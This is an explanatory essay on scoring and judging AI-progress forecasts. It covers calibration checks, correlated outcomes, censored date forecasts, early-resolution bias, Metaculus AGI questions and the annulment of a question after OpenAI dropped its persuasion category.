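The probability integral transform (PIT) uses more of the forecast. It is the probability the forecaster gave to values at or below the outcome, or F(y) in the notation for the continuous ranked probability score. If a forecaster gave a 70% chance that the best score on a benchmark would be 82 or less, and the best score is 82, the PIT value is 0.70. Calibrated forecasts produce PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1, since a tenth of outcomes should land in each tenth of the forecast distribution.

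The table shows ten invented PIT values for each of two forecasters.

| Forecaster | PIT values | Outcomes in the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.62, 0.71, 0.78, 0.81, 0.86, 0.90, 0.93, 0.97, 0.99 | 3 of 10 |
| B | 0.02, 0.04, 0.09, 0.15, 0.38, 0.55, 0.66, 0.88, 0.94, 0.98 | 3 of 10 |

Forecasters A and B have the same poor coverage, 30% where it should be 50%. Every outcome was above A's median, so A's forecasts were too low. B's outcomes clustered at both ends, forming a U shape. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) explains that this shape means the ranges were too narrow, while a hump in the middle would mean they were too wide. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) shows that coverage at every level contains the same information as PIT values folded at the middle, which keep each outcome's distance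 from the median but not which side it fell on, so coverage alone can't distinguish A from B.

Panels that collect only the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles allow a coarser version of the same check. These percentiles divide the possible outcomes into four slots, and about a quarter of actual outcomes should land in each. When a quantity can take only a few values, such as the number of companies that pass some test, F rises in jumps. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (2026) sets out the usual solution, which is to pick a random point within the jump. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance that no company will pass and none does, the PIT value is a random number between 0 and 0.7.

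Evenly spread PIT values don't show that forecasts are informative, or that they are calibrated on each benchmark. A forecaster who always gives the historical spread of outcomes will produce even PIT values without knowing anything about the particular case. Opposite errors can also cancel out. If every forecast of a coding benchmark is too high, with PIT values between 0 and 0.5, and every forecast of a maths benchmark is too low, with values between 0.5 and 1, the combined set can be perfectly even. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that an even spread doesn't guarantee calibration in every relevant sense. Separate histograms for coding and maths would reveal the problem, but each would have only half the data.

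### How much chance alone can explain

A calibrated forecaster's observed frequencies will rarely match the stated probabilities exactly. If 100 independent events each have an 80% chance, the expected number that happen is 80, but anything from about 72 to 88 is unremarkable. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) therefore recommends testing whether the difference between the frequencies and the probabilities is larger than chance would produce.

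Chance affects the result much more with 20 questions. If 20 independent events were each given 10%, two should happen on average, but five or more will happen about 4% of the time even if 10% was the correct probability for each. Five would be grounds for suspicion, but weaker grounds if the critic had picked the worst of ten panels, since the chance that at least one of ten calibrated panels does this badly is about 36%.

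The miscalibration term is also biased, because chance can only push it up from zero. The forecaster with 20 benchmark questions had a miscalibration of 0.025, but a perfectly calibrated person who made the same 20 forecasts would average 0.0245 from luck alone. Siegert describes a correction for this bias, due to Ferro and Fricker, which reduces the 0.025 to about 0.001.

Counting all the events together is a more sensitive test when the forecasts err in the same direction. The probabilities in the 20 forecasts add up to 7 expected events, and 10 happened. If the forecaster were calibrated and the questions were independent, 10 or more would happen about 7% of the time.

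Larger miscalibration takes fewer questions to detect. Suppose events that a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen 20% of the time. A test with a 5% false-positive rate needs about 70 to 80 independent questions, all with forecasts of 10%, to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the events happen 15% of the time, it needs roughly 250. Few groups have answered that many AI questions at a single probability.

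Even weather forecasters, who have far more data, get wide margins of error when they estimate miscalibration. Siegert's temperature forecasts for Dresden covered every day for ten years, more than 3,000 cases. The estimated miscalibration was 0.0009, and two standard errors were about as large. The data showed that the miscalibration was small, but not that it differed from zero.

### When one fast year moves every question

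All these calculations assume that questions resolve independently, but the outcomes of many AI questions share a common cause. If a company releases an unexpectedly strong model in March, the model may pass thresholds in maths, coding and science that forecasters had each given a 10% chance of being passed. A forecaster who expected slower progress will then be wrong about all of them.

When the outcomes of any two questions have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the observed frequency is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for n independent questions. Researchers who assign whole classes to a treatment use the same factor, since pupils in one class tend to resemble each other. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls it the design effect. Dividing the number of questions by it gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

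n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.2, 20 questions are worth 20/4.8, or about 4.

| Correlation between outcomes | 20 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Adding correlated questions soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent questions can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between questions. At a correlation of 0.2, a thousand questions provide no more information than five independent ones.

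This correlation makes a run of surprises weaker evidence of poor calibration. One way to model it is to let the true frequency vary from year to year around 10%, higher in fast years and lower in slow ones. With a beta distribution for the yearly frequency and a correlation of 0.2, the chance that five or more of 20 events happen rises from 4% to about 16%, and the chance that none happens rises from 12% to 46%. A forecaster whose 10% is right in the long run would therefore seem to have overestimated progress in nearly half of all years and badly underestimated it in about one year in six.

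Five of twenty long shots coming true in one year is therefore weak evidence that a group is miscalibrated, and two coming true is weak evidence that it is well calibrated. The correlation doesn't change the expected number, which is still two, so if five of twenty come true year after year, 10% was too low. The forecasters should have allowed for the possibility of a fast year when they chose that probability.

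The 0.2 is assumed, not measured. There is good evidence that models' scores on different AI benchmarks rise together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, compared 96 versions of AI models on twelve benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79, with every pair positive. A model's release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that one capability number per model predicts scores on many benchmarks well, though some models are strong at coding and poor at maths and vision. These studies measure correlations between models' scores, but the formula needs the correlation between question outcomes, given what forecasters already expected. Forecasters expect much of the common rise in scores, and only the unexpected part makes their forecasts fail together. The correlation between outcomes could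 be well below 0.79 and still make 100 questions only as informative as a handful of independent ones.

Spreading questions over several periods provides more independent evidence than adding questions to a single period. If 100 questions cover a single year and have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about 5 independent ones. If they cover five years, with 20 in each, and the years are independent, they are worth about 21. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods for this reason. Five consecutive years of AI progress may not be fully independent, since the same wave of investment can speed up all of them.

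Luck affects comparisons less when forecasters answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, and the shared difficulty cancels out. *ForecastBench* (2024) therefore compares AI models in pairs. It acknowledges that its tests treat questions as independent and may therefore overstate their confidence, but says the variety of topics should limit the problem. When all the questions are about AI progress, pairing still leaves one large source of luck. After a fast year, someone who always expects fast progress will beat a more careful forecaster on almost every question. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system could exploit this by betting confidently on a few underlying trends that decide many questions.

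### A shared error of direction or general overconfidence

Suppose that events a panel gives a 10% chance happen 25% of the time, over enough separate periods to rule out luck. People often call such a panel overconfident, but it may instead expect too little progress across all its forecasts. An overconfident panel should move all its forecasts towards the middle, while one that expects too little progress should raise them all, including the high ones.

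Questions with high forecasts can distinguish these explanations, but long shots can't, because both explanations imply that long shots will happen more often than forecast. The frequencies in this table are invented.

| Stated probability of an AI milestone | Frequency if the panel is overconfident | Frequency if it expects too little progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 75% | 97% |

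A reliability diagram can show that a panel expects too little progress only if "yes" always means faster progress. Suppose half the questions ask whether AI will pass a threshold and half ask whether it will fail to pass. If the panel expects too little progress, events it gives a 10% chance might happen 25% of the time in the first half and 3% in the second, for an average of 14%. Its 90% events might happen 97% and 75% of the time, for an average of 86%. The combined diagram would show only slight overconfidence, even though the panel had greatly underestimated progress. Before drawing the diagram, the analyst should reword the questions so that "yes" always means faster progress.

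Another decomposition of the Brier score, by the psychologist Frank Yates, separates out errors of direction, where forecasts are too high or too low on average. Its term "calibration in the large" is the squared difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, rearranges the formula so that each of its three terms is at least zero, and the total is zero only when every forecast is perfect. In the example with 20 benchmark questions, the average forecast was 35% and half the events happened, so this term is 0.15², or 0.0225. That is nine-tenths of the measured miscalibration of 0.025, so if the miscalibration were real rather than luck, it would be almost entirely an error of direction. An overconfident forecaster might give 10% to ten events, of which three happened,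 and 90% to ten others, of which seven happened. Their miscalibration would be larger (0.04), but this term would be zero.

For numerical forecasts, the equivalent test is to separately count the outcomes above the 75th percentile and those below the 25th. If progress is faster than the panel expects, too many outcomes will be above and too few below. If the panel is overconfident, there will be too many on both sides.

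Questions from other fields can also help distinguish overconfidence from a bias in one direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the same groups of forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture. This suggests that they don't expect too little of new technology in general. They may have been overconfident, since people whose ranges are too narrow will miss in both directions, or they may have made two unrelated errors of direction, one about AI and one about climate technology. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to count the outcomes above and below the forecasters' ranges in each field over several periods, including at least one in which AI progress was slower than they expected.

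## Scoring a forecast of when something will happen

Many of the best-known AI forecasts are distributions over dates for events that haven't happened yet. If someone's median date for AGI is 2035, a scorer in October 2026 knows only that the actual date is still in the future. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. The term is common in medical research, where studies often end while some patients are still alive.

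A right-censored forecast can still be scored, because the forecaster gave a probability to the event happening later than now. Scoring only the forecasts whose events have happened gives wrong rankings, because the earliest events favor forecasters who expect everything early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products, about 21% of which had failed after four months. On those products alone, a forecaster who expected failures too early had a mean CRPS of 0.24 and beat the ideal forecaster, who had 0.32.

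### The censored logarithmic score

To score every forecast, the scorer fixes a cut-off date τ. F(t) is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by time t, and f(t) is the density, or the probability per year at that moment. The penalty is

- −ln f(t) if the event happened at time t, before the cut-off
- −ln(1 − F(τ)) if it had not happened by the cut-off.

The size of the first penalty depends on whether f is measured per year or per month, but the gap between two forecasters doesn't.

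Suppose two people make forecasts at the start of 2026, and each assumes a constant hazard, meaning that the event has the same chance of happening each year if it hasn't happened already. One has a median three years away, which implies a hazard of 20.6% a year. The other has a median 25 years away, which implies 2.7%. The first forecaster therefore gives a 79.4% probability that 2026 will pass without the event, and the second gives 97.3%. If the event doesn't happen that year, their penalties under the logarithmic score are 0.23 and 0.03, and the ratio of their probabilities favours the later forecast by 1.23 to 1.

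If the event instead happens at the end of 2028, the first forecaster had given that moment a probability density of 11.6% per year and the second had given it 2.6%, which favours the forecast of the earlier date by about 4.5 to 1.

| Time of check | If the event hasn't happened, odds favouring the later forecaster | If it happens just then, odds favouring the earlier forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 1.23 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
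| End of 2028 | 1.84 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| End of 2030 | 2.8 to 1 | 3.0 to 1 |
| End of 2035 | 7.6 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

A single year without the event is weak evidence between the two forecasts. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally at the start of 2026 should end that year trusting the one who predicted a later date 55% to 45%, and the odds won't reach 10 to 1 until 2037. Even if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the first forecaster's median date, that doesn't count much against the forecast, because the forecaster gave it an even chance.

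How much a missed date counts against a forecaster depends on the whole distribution, and committing to a narrow range of dates is riskier. Suppose a third person also has a median in 2028 but puts 80% of the probability in that year, 10% before it and 10% after. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the odds favour the 25-year forecaster over this one by 9.2 to 1.

### The truncated CRPS

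The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, and for a date forecast the thresholds are dates. Taggart and colleagues stop the sum at the cut-off:

CRPS up to τ = ∫₀^τ (F(s) − 1{t ≤ s})² ds.

The scorer only needs to know whether the event had happened by each date up to τ, and the penalty is in years. These are the penalties for the forecasters with medians of 3 and 25 years.

| Cut-off | Outcome | Median 3 years away | Median 25 years away |
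|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028 | Event at the end of 2026 | 0.84 | 1.79 |
| End of 2028 | No event | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| End of 2028 | Event on the last day of 2028 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | Event at the end of 2028 | 0.62 | 1.61 |

In the third row, the later forecaster wins by a wide margin even though the event happened on the earlier forecaster's median date. This is because the event had not yet happened on nearly every day before the cut-off, and the later forecaster had been more confident of that. If the cut-off were two years later, the earlier forecaster would score better. The score is proper at either cut-off, but a scorer who chose the cut-off after seeing the outcome could also choose which forecaster wins.

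The cut-off also determines whose needs the score reflects. Taggart and colleagues simulated one forecaster who was well informed but expected failures later than they happened, and another who was less informed but unbiased. The first scored better with a cut-off at six months (0.38 against 0.44) and worse with a cut-off at twelve (0.94 against 0.92). A score with a cut-off at 2028 measures how useful a forecast was for decisions that depended on whether the event would happen before then, but not how useful it was for decisions for the 2040s.

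### Median dates can be scored early and mean dates can't

Taggart and colleagues prove that when a panel publishes only a median date, or any other single percentile, a scorer can still evaluate it at a fixed cut-off. The scorer replaces every date after the cut-off with the cut-off itself, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then applies the usual quantile loss. Suppose the cut-off is the end of 2030, and one forecaster's median is 2051 while another's is the end of 2028. The 2051 median counts as the end of 2030. If the event happens at the end of 2027, the first forecaster has missed by three years and the second by one. If the event hasn't happened by the cut-off, the first has missed by zero years and the second by two.

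However, medians of 2040 and 2090 get identical scores whatever happens before 2031. In the product simulation, two forecasters' 90th percentiles both lay beyond a six-month cut-off in about 97% of cases. The scores for these percentiles differed so little that 10,000 cases weren't enough to tell the forecasters apart, although 500,000 were. The scores for their 10th percentiles didn't have this problem. For an event as distant as many people think AGI is, a panel that wants useful scores within a few years should ask each expert for the date by which they see a 10% chance of it happening, as well as the median.

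Mean dates are harder to score, because a small chance of a very late date can change the mean without changing anything before the cut-off. Suppose one person gives 90% to an event happening in exactly one year and 10% to it happening in 11 years. Another also gives 90% to one year but puts the other 10% at 31 years. Their medians are both one year, but their means are two years and four. Nothing that happens in the first ten years can show which of them is right, so no score calculated at year ten can reward each for reporting their own mean. Taggart and colleagues show that this problem affects every scoring formula for the mean. It is a serious problem for AI forecasts, since many people give some probability to "never", which makes the mean date infinite. The truncated CRPS and the censored logarithmic score need no adjustment for "never", because it counts as later than the cut-off.

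### Scores that stop being proper under censoring

A proper score can become improper when someone adapts it to events that haven't happened, as with the survival-CRPS, a score from medical statistics. If the event happens before the cut-off, it uses the full CRPS, including the part of the distribution after the cut-off. If the event doesn't happen in time, it uses only the part before the cut-off. Moving probability from just after the cut-off to later dates can therefore worsen a forecaster's score but never improve it. The best strategy is to pretend that the event, if it hasn't happened by the cut-off, is certain to follow immediately. With a cut-off at two months, this score ranked the simulated forecaster who expected failures too early above the ideal one.

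Another faulty method uses the forecast being scored to fill in missing outcomes. When an event hasn't happened, some scores spread the outcome over later dates using a set of weights. If the scorer takes those weights from the forecast, a forecaster can raise their score by changing them. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) tested such scores on simulated data with a known true distribution, under four patterns of censoring. A logarithmic score with weights taken from the forecast ranked the true forecast second in three of them. In the fourth, where the researchers had designed the rival forecasts to exploit the weakness, a version of the CRPS ranked the true forecast last of five. The researchers' own scores ranked it first every time.

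When the data are censored at a cut-off, one remedy is to censor the forecast in the same way and then apply an ordinary proper score. The censored logarithmic score and the truncated CRPS both work this way. If the cut-off varies from case to case and is only partly known, the scorer averages over the possible cut-offs, with weights that don't depend on the forecast.

That averaging is valid only if the time when observation stops is unrelated to the time of the event, after accounting for known facts. AI questions can easily break this condition. For example, if a researcher decides to review old forecasts just after a surprising breakthrough, the cut-off will favor forecasters who predicted early dates. Fixing the cut-off date in advance avoids this problem. Jonkers and colleagues also describe a limit that applies whichever score is used, which is that two years of observation can't test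 a five-year probability without assumptions about the later years.

### Questions that close early close as yes

A yes/no question with a distant deadline, such as "Will an AI system do X by the end of 2030?", can resolve yes on any day up to the deadline but can't resolve no until the deadline passes. This creates a selection problem, because anyone who collects the resolved questions before then gets only the yeses.

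If 100 such questions open at the start of 2026, each with a sound forecast of 50% and a constant hazard, about 13 will have resolved yes by the end of the year and the other 87 will still be open. In a table of resolved questions, all 13 events given a 50% chance will have happened. If the table also includes 100 questions due at the end of 2026, again with sound forecasts of 50%, about 63 of the 113 events will have happened, or 56%. The forecasters would appear to have expected too little progress even though every forecast was sound.

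Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this bias with a simulated forecaster who knew every probability exactly. The forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline had passed. He then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, only 35 of which were scheduled to resolve after he collected the data. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Those 35 questions, 1.7% of the total, raised the observed frequency of events at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for the bias in its public track record, but people who compile their own lists of AI predictions that came true early often don't.

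The remedy is to score whole cohorts. A scorer takes all the questions that were due by a given past date and leaves out any question with a later deadline, even if it has already resolved yes, until that deadline arrives. The drawback is that a cohort of "by 2030" questions can't be scored before 2031. Lehmann prefers to collect a distribution over dates from the start. In the invented example, each forecaster would then have given about 13% to the event happening by the end of 2026, and a scorer could compare that with the 13 events out of 100 that had happened by then. If forecasters gave only the 50%, the scorer has to assume how it was spread over the five years.

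The bias is reversed when a question asks whether something will stay as it is. "Will humans still hold the record on X at the end of 2030?" can resolve early only as "no", so forecasts on such questions look too high in an interim sample.

### Early payment and early dates

Questions that can resolve early also give forecasters who want points soon a reason to overstate the chance of an early event, because only an early event brings an early reward. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that this preference makes a proper score improper if the score is awarded as soon as the outcome is known. A forecaster who thinks an event is certain to happen within ten years, and equally likely at any moment in that period, has a true median of five years. If the forecaster values rewards 10% less for each year of delay and the score is the CRPS, the best median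 to report is 3.7 years.

They looked for this effect in the forecasts of 202 Metaculus users and included only questions whose deadlines had passed, which avoided the selection problem. For events that happened 30% of the time, their fitted model gives an average forecast of 32.9% if the event had a fixed date and 36.4% if it could come early. For events that happened 70% of the time and could come early, the average forecast was 79%. The gap persisted when they compared forecasts made by the same person and balanced the topics.

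The gap is real, but it may come from people overestimating how often things change rather than from impatience. Hoga and Lehmann reply that the error reverses when a question asks whether the event will *not* happen, which they find implausible for a cognitive bias. But overestimating change would produce the same reversal, because people would give too little probability to things staying as they are. The size of the effect on AGI dates is unknown, since only 3% of the forecasts on events that could come early concerned AI, and half of all the forecasts had horizons of less than four months.

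Metaculus already guards against a related incentive to forecast too high at first. It averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question, and its *Scores FAQ* explains why a question that resolves early must still count the remaining days, with a score of zero. Without those days, someone forecasting whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 could gain by starting near 100% and lowering the forecast later. If the landing came early, only the high forecasts would count, but if it never came, years of low forecasts would dilute them. The rule fixes each day's weight in advance. It doesn't change when people receive their points, so the incentive that Hoga and Lehmann describe remains. They suggest holding back all rewards until the scheduled date.

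### How a sound forecast should change over time

While an event is pending, the forecaster's revisions also provide evidence. If the event and deadline are fixed, a rational forecaster's next change should be unpredictable. Someone who expects to raise a forecast from 30% to 40% next month already has a reason to say 40%.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turn this into a statistical test. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a single change from p₀ to p₁, the average of p₁ must equal p₀, so the average fall in uncertainty is the average of p₁² − p₀², which equals the average of (p₁ − p₀)². A forecast that starts at 20% and eventually resolves should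 therefore have an expected total movement of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16.

A forecast that swings from 20% to 50% and back twice in a year has a movement of 4 × 0.3² = 0.36, although the forecaster ends the year as uncertain as before. Many histories like that would suggest overreaction to news. A forecast that climbs from 50% to 100% in ten steps of five points has a movement of only 0.025, against a fall in uncertainty of 0.25. If each step had been equally likely to go up or down, ten rises in a row would have had a chance of 1 in 1,024, so the forecaster was probably reacting too slowly. However, movement should equal the fall in uncertainty only on average, and one question gives one history. Forecasts on AI questions often move together, so a large set of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts.

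Forecasts of a median date don't follow this rule, because the median moves later as time passes without the event, even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. The forecaster who began 2026 with a constant hazard and a median at the end of 2028 should, after a year with no relevant news, have a median at the end of 2029. Someone who thought the event equally likely at any time in the ten years from 2026 would move the median from the start of 2031 to the middle of that year. A forecaster mocked for always putting AGI the same number of years away may be applying a constant hazard consistently.

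Probabilities for a fixed deadline also fall while the event fails to happen. At the start of 2026, the forecaster with the three-year median gives the event a 68.5% chance of happening by the end of 2030. If it doesn't happen in 2026, this should drop to 60.3%. The forecaster couldn't have predicted the change at the start of 2026, because there was a 20.6% chance that the event would happen that year and raise the probability to 100%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 68.5%. For AGI, the record so far contains only years without the event, so a critic has to allow for the expected decline before looking for errors.

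The calculation is simple if the forecaster gave a full distribution. Remove the part that lies in the past and rescale the rest:

expected chance by date t = (F(t) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now)).

The difference between this figure and the new forecast is the forecaster's response to news.

### Metaculus' dates for general AI

Two long-running Metaculus questions ask when the first "weakly general" AI system and the first general AI system will arrive. Sarma and colleagues report that the dates on such questions have moved from 50 years away to five, even where the criteria require robotics. Time passing can only have pushed these dates later, so forecasters must have moved them earlier in response to news about AI, by more than enough to offset that effect.

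The move in the median is weaker evidence of an earlier mistake than it seems. Suppose the median was 50 years away in 2020 and five years away in 2025, and each forecast assumed a constant chance of arrival per year until the event happens. The probability of arrival by 2030 then rose from 13% to 50%. If the forecasts are sound, half of the events that reach 50% go on to happen. At most 26% of events first given a 13% chance can therefore reach 50%, because otherwise more than 13% of them would happen. A forecaster who was right to say 13% in 2020 could have made this revision up to about one time in four.

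When an event is far away, changes in its median date exaggerate how much the forecast has been revised. In the survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 editions. If the chance of arrival in any year, given that it hasn't happened yet, is constant, this thirteen-year shift means the chance of arrival by 2047 rose from 37% to 50%. The review argues that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because surveys, prediction markets and computing-based models all show it. This agreement is some evidence, but survey respondents and users of forecasting platforms read the same news about the same AI models, so their revisions are far from independent.

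On 26 July 2026, Metaculus' list of AGI questions showed a date of 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. If forecasters assume a constant hazard, a year with no event and no surprising news should move these dates to August 2029 and October 2033. The dates would move less if the forecasters' distributions were narrower. If the first date is still August 2028 next summer, a chart of the median would show a flat line, but forecasters could have become considerably more confident. A change in who is forecasting could also have kept the median there.

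### The AI Futures authors' dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publish revised forecast dates every few months. Their main near-term milestone is now the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In their second update of 2026, they said their timelines were slightly shorter than in April.

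Kokotajlo's median estimates for a simple version of the forecast imply an automated coder in the first half of 2028. He thinks AI currently makes software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Halstead puts the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, lower than the 70% from the group's full model, because he thinks the model is too confident.

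With a median about two years away and a constant hazard, each quiet quarter should move the date a quarter of a year later. The date instead became slightly earlier, which suggests that the authors took the intervening news as a sign of faster progress. But in the same update they also added two new ways of estimating the date and made clear that their forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from government intervention. Earlier forecasts had been vague about this. Leaving out possible slowdowns makes a date earlier even without any news about AI.

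The milestone has also changed. *AI 2027* originally forecast a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat more capable than an automated coder. Lifland's median for it was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028, and he now thinks his later date looks more accurate. A chart that connected his 2030 median to a 2026 date for an automated coder would mix a change of opinion with a change in the event being forecast.

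Halstead's forecast of a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 is easier to follow over time, because it attaches a probability to a fixed deadline. If his hazard rate is constant, the forecast should fall to just under 50% after a year with no automated coder and no surprising news.

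## How a question is settled, and what happens when the yardstick changes

The scoring methods described so far require a known outcome. Someone has to rule on whether the event happened, which is often difficult for AI questions. By the deadline, researchers may have replaced the benchmark, or a company may have stopped publishing the rating that the question relies on.

### Rulings, appeals and annulment

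Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters accept the written text as the basis for their scores, so the platform's administrators keep to a reasonable reading of it whenever they can. If the background material contradicts the criteria, the criteria take precedence.

Since April 2023, Metaculus has had two labels for questions it cancels. Administrators call a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, perhaps because reports conflict. They call it "annulled" if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them, or if a key assumption behind the question turned out to be false.

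Rewording an open question can be unfair to people who understood the old wording correctly. Metaculus therefore prefers to clarify a question soon after it opens, or to add detail that barely changes the meaning. Forecasters who dispute a ruling can appeal to the administrators, who sometimes reverse their mistakes. Forecasters who didn't raise the problem while the question was open need stronger evidence.

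A corrected result can change a forecaster's record considerably. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest about AI progress in 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Their median forecast for the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, was 60%. Epoch AI first gave the actual result as 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 percentage points to 12.6.

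Bosse and colleagues report that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. They estimate that 3.9% of the questions written by their automated system need annulment (95% interval 1.1% to 8.4%). This is weak evidence that the system writes better questions than people do, because the interval includes Metaculus' rate and the system's questions all closed within about three months, which left little time for a source to disappear.

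The possibility of annulment also changes what a forecaster should report. Suppose someone thinks a question has a 20% chance of resolving yes, a 40% chance of resolving no and a 40% chance of annulment. Annulled questions aren't scored, so under a proper score the best report is the chance of a yes if the question isn't annulled, which is 20/(20 + 40), or 33%. A reader who took 33% as the overall chance of a yes would overestimate it.

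This problem is worst when a question can't realistically resolve no. An invented example is "Will it emerge that an AI company secretly had AGI in 2026?" If the question has no deadline and administrators would eventually annul it for lack of evidence, only a yes resolution can be scored. Forecasters then score best by reporting 100%, whatever they believe. Metaculus warns against such questions.

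### The text of a general-AI question

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* is an early version of the question that now asks about "weakly general" AI. It requires "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

- reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person by conversation, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" (the Loebner Prize was a contest for chatbots)
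- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

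Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a claim by the business professor Ethan Mollick that AI had reportedly met every condition except the Atari game. He credited the Turing test to GPT-4.5, the Winograd challenge to GPT-3 and the SAT to GPT-4, but the question requires one system to do everything. A newer model may well pass all of these tests, but someone still has to demonstrate it or credibly claim it.

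The Turing test condition depends on the words "of the type". Whoever resolves the question could accept a short chat with untrained judges, in which case the condition may already be met. Metaculus' administrators have said they read it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, which is much harder to pass. One advantage of the loose wording is that the question doesn't depend on the Loebner Prize continuing. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* did, and closed as ambiguous.

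The limit of ten SAT exams in the training data could block a yes even for a model that gets every answer right. Outsiders can't check whether a model meets the limit if its developer keeps the training data private, and text gathered from the web may well contain more than ten exams. A strict judge would refuse to resolve the question without proof, while a lenient one would reason that the limit was meant to rule out memorisation and accept good results on new exam questions. For the Atari condition, a judge would similarly have to decide whether a model that has read a guide to the game has learned it "based on just visual inputs".

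The question defines "unified" as integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This definition is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs. But a single network trained specifically on these four tasks might satisfy the wording without being much use for anything else.

The evidence can be a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers", so a company's word may be enough if the judge finds it credible. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. Metaculus's current guidelines no longer allow authors this authority.

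The resolution date is the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the panel votes much later. If the panel ruled in 2029 that a system described in 2027 had qualified, everyone who made a forecast in 2028 would have been predicting something that had already happened.

Small differences in wording can let the developer, rather than the judges, decide how a question resolves. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies a harder Metaculus question, whose tests include assembling a model Ferrari with a robot. A demonstration, a developer's credible statement or a committee vote can settle the Manifold question, "whichever comes first", so a company's claim could decide it before the committee met. Manifold also says it will use the same criteria as Metaculus, but not that it will follow Metaculus's rulings, so the two platforms could reach different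 outcomes from the same text.

### When a company abolishes the category

The AI Digest survey included several questions about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's system for rating how dangerous its models could be. In one, respondents forecast whether OpenAI would report a model with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on Persuasion" by the end of 2025. Pre-mitigation means before the company adds safeguards. The median forecast was 40%, while a copy of the question on Metaculus, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025*, showed 15%.

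On 15 April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* with three tracked categories, which don't include persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion risks in other ways, such as restricting the use of its products for political campaigning. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's reason for leaving persuasion out, that it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harms, and finds it unconvincing.

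The survey's organisers annulled the question. A judge who read it literally could have ruled no, because OpenAI had reported no such score by the deadline. A forecast of 40% would then have had a Brier score of 0.16, and a forecast of 15% would have scored 0.02. Annulment is the fairer ruling if forecasters had assumed that OpenAI would keep rating persuasion. But it gives no credit to anyone who gave a low probability because they expected the company to change its framework.

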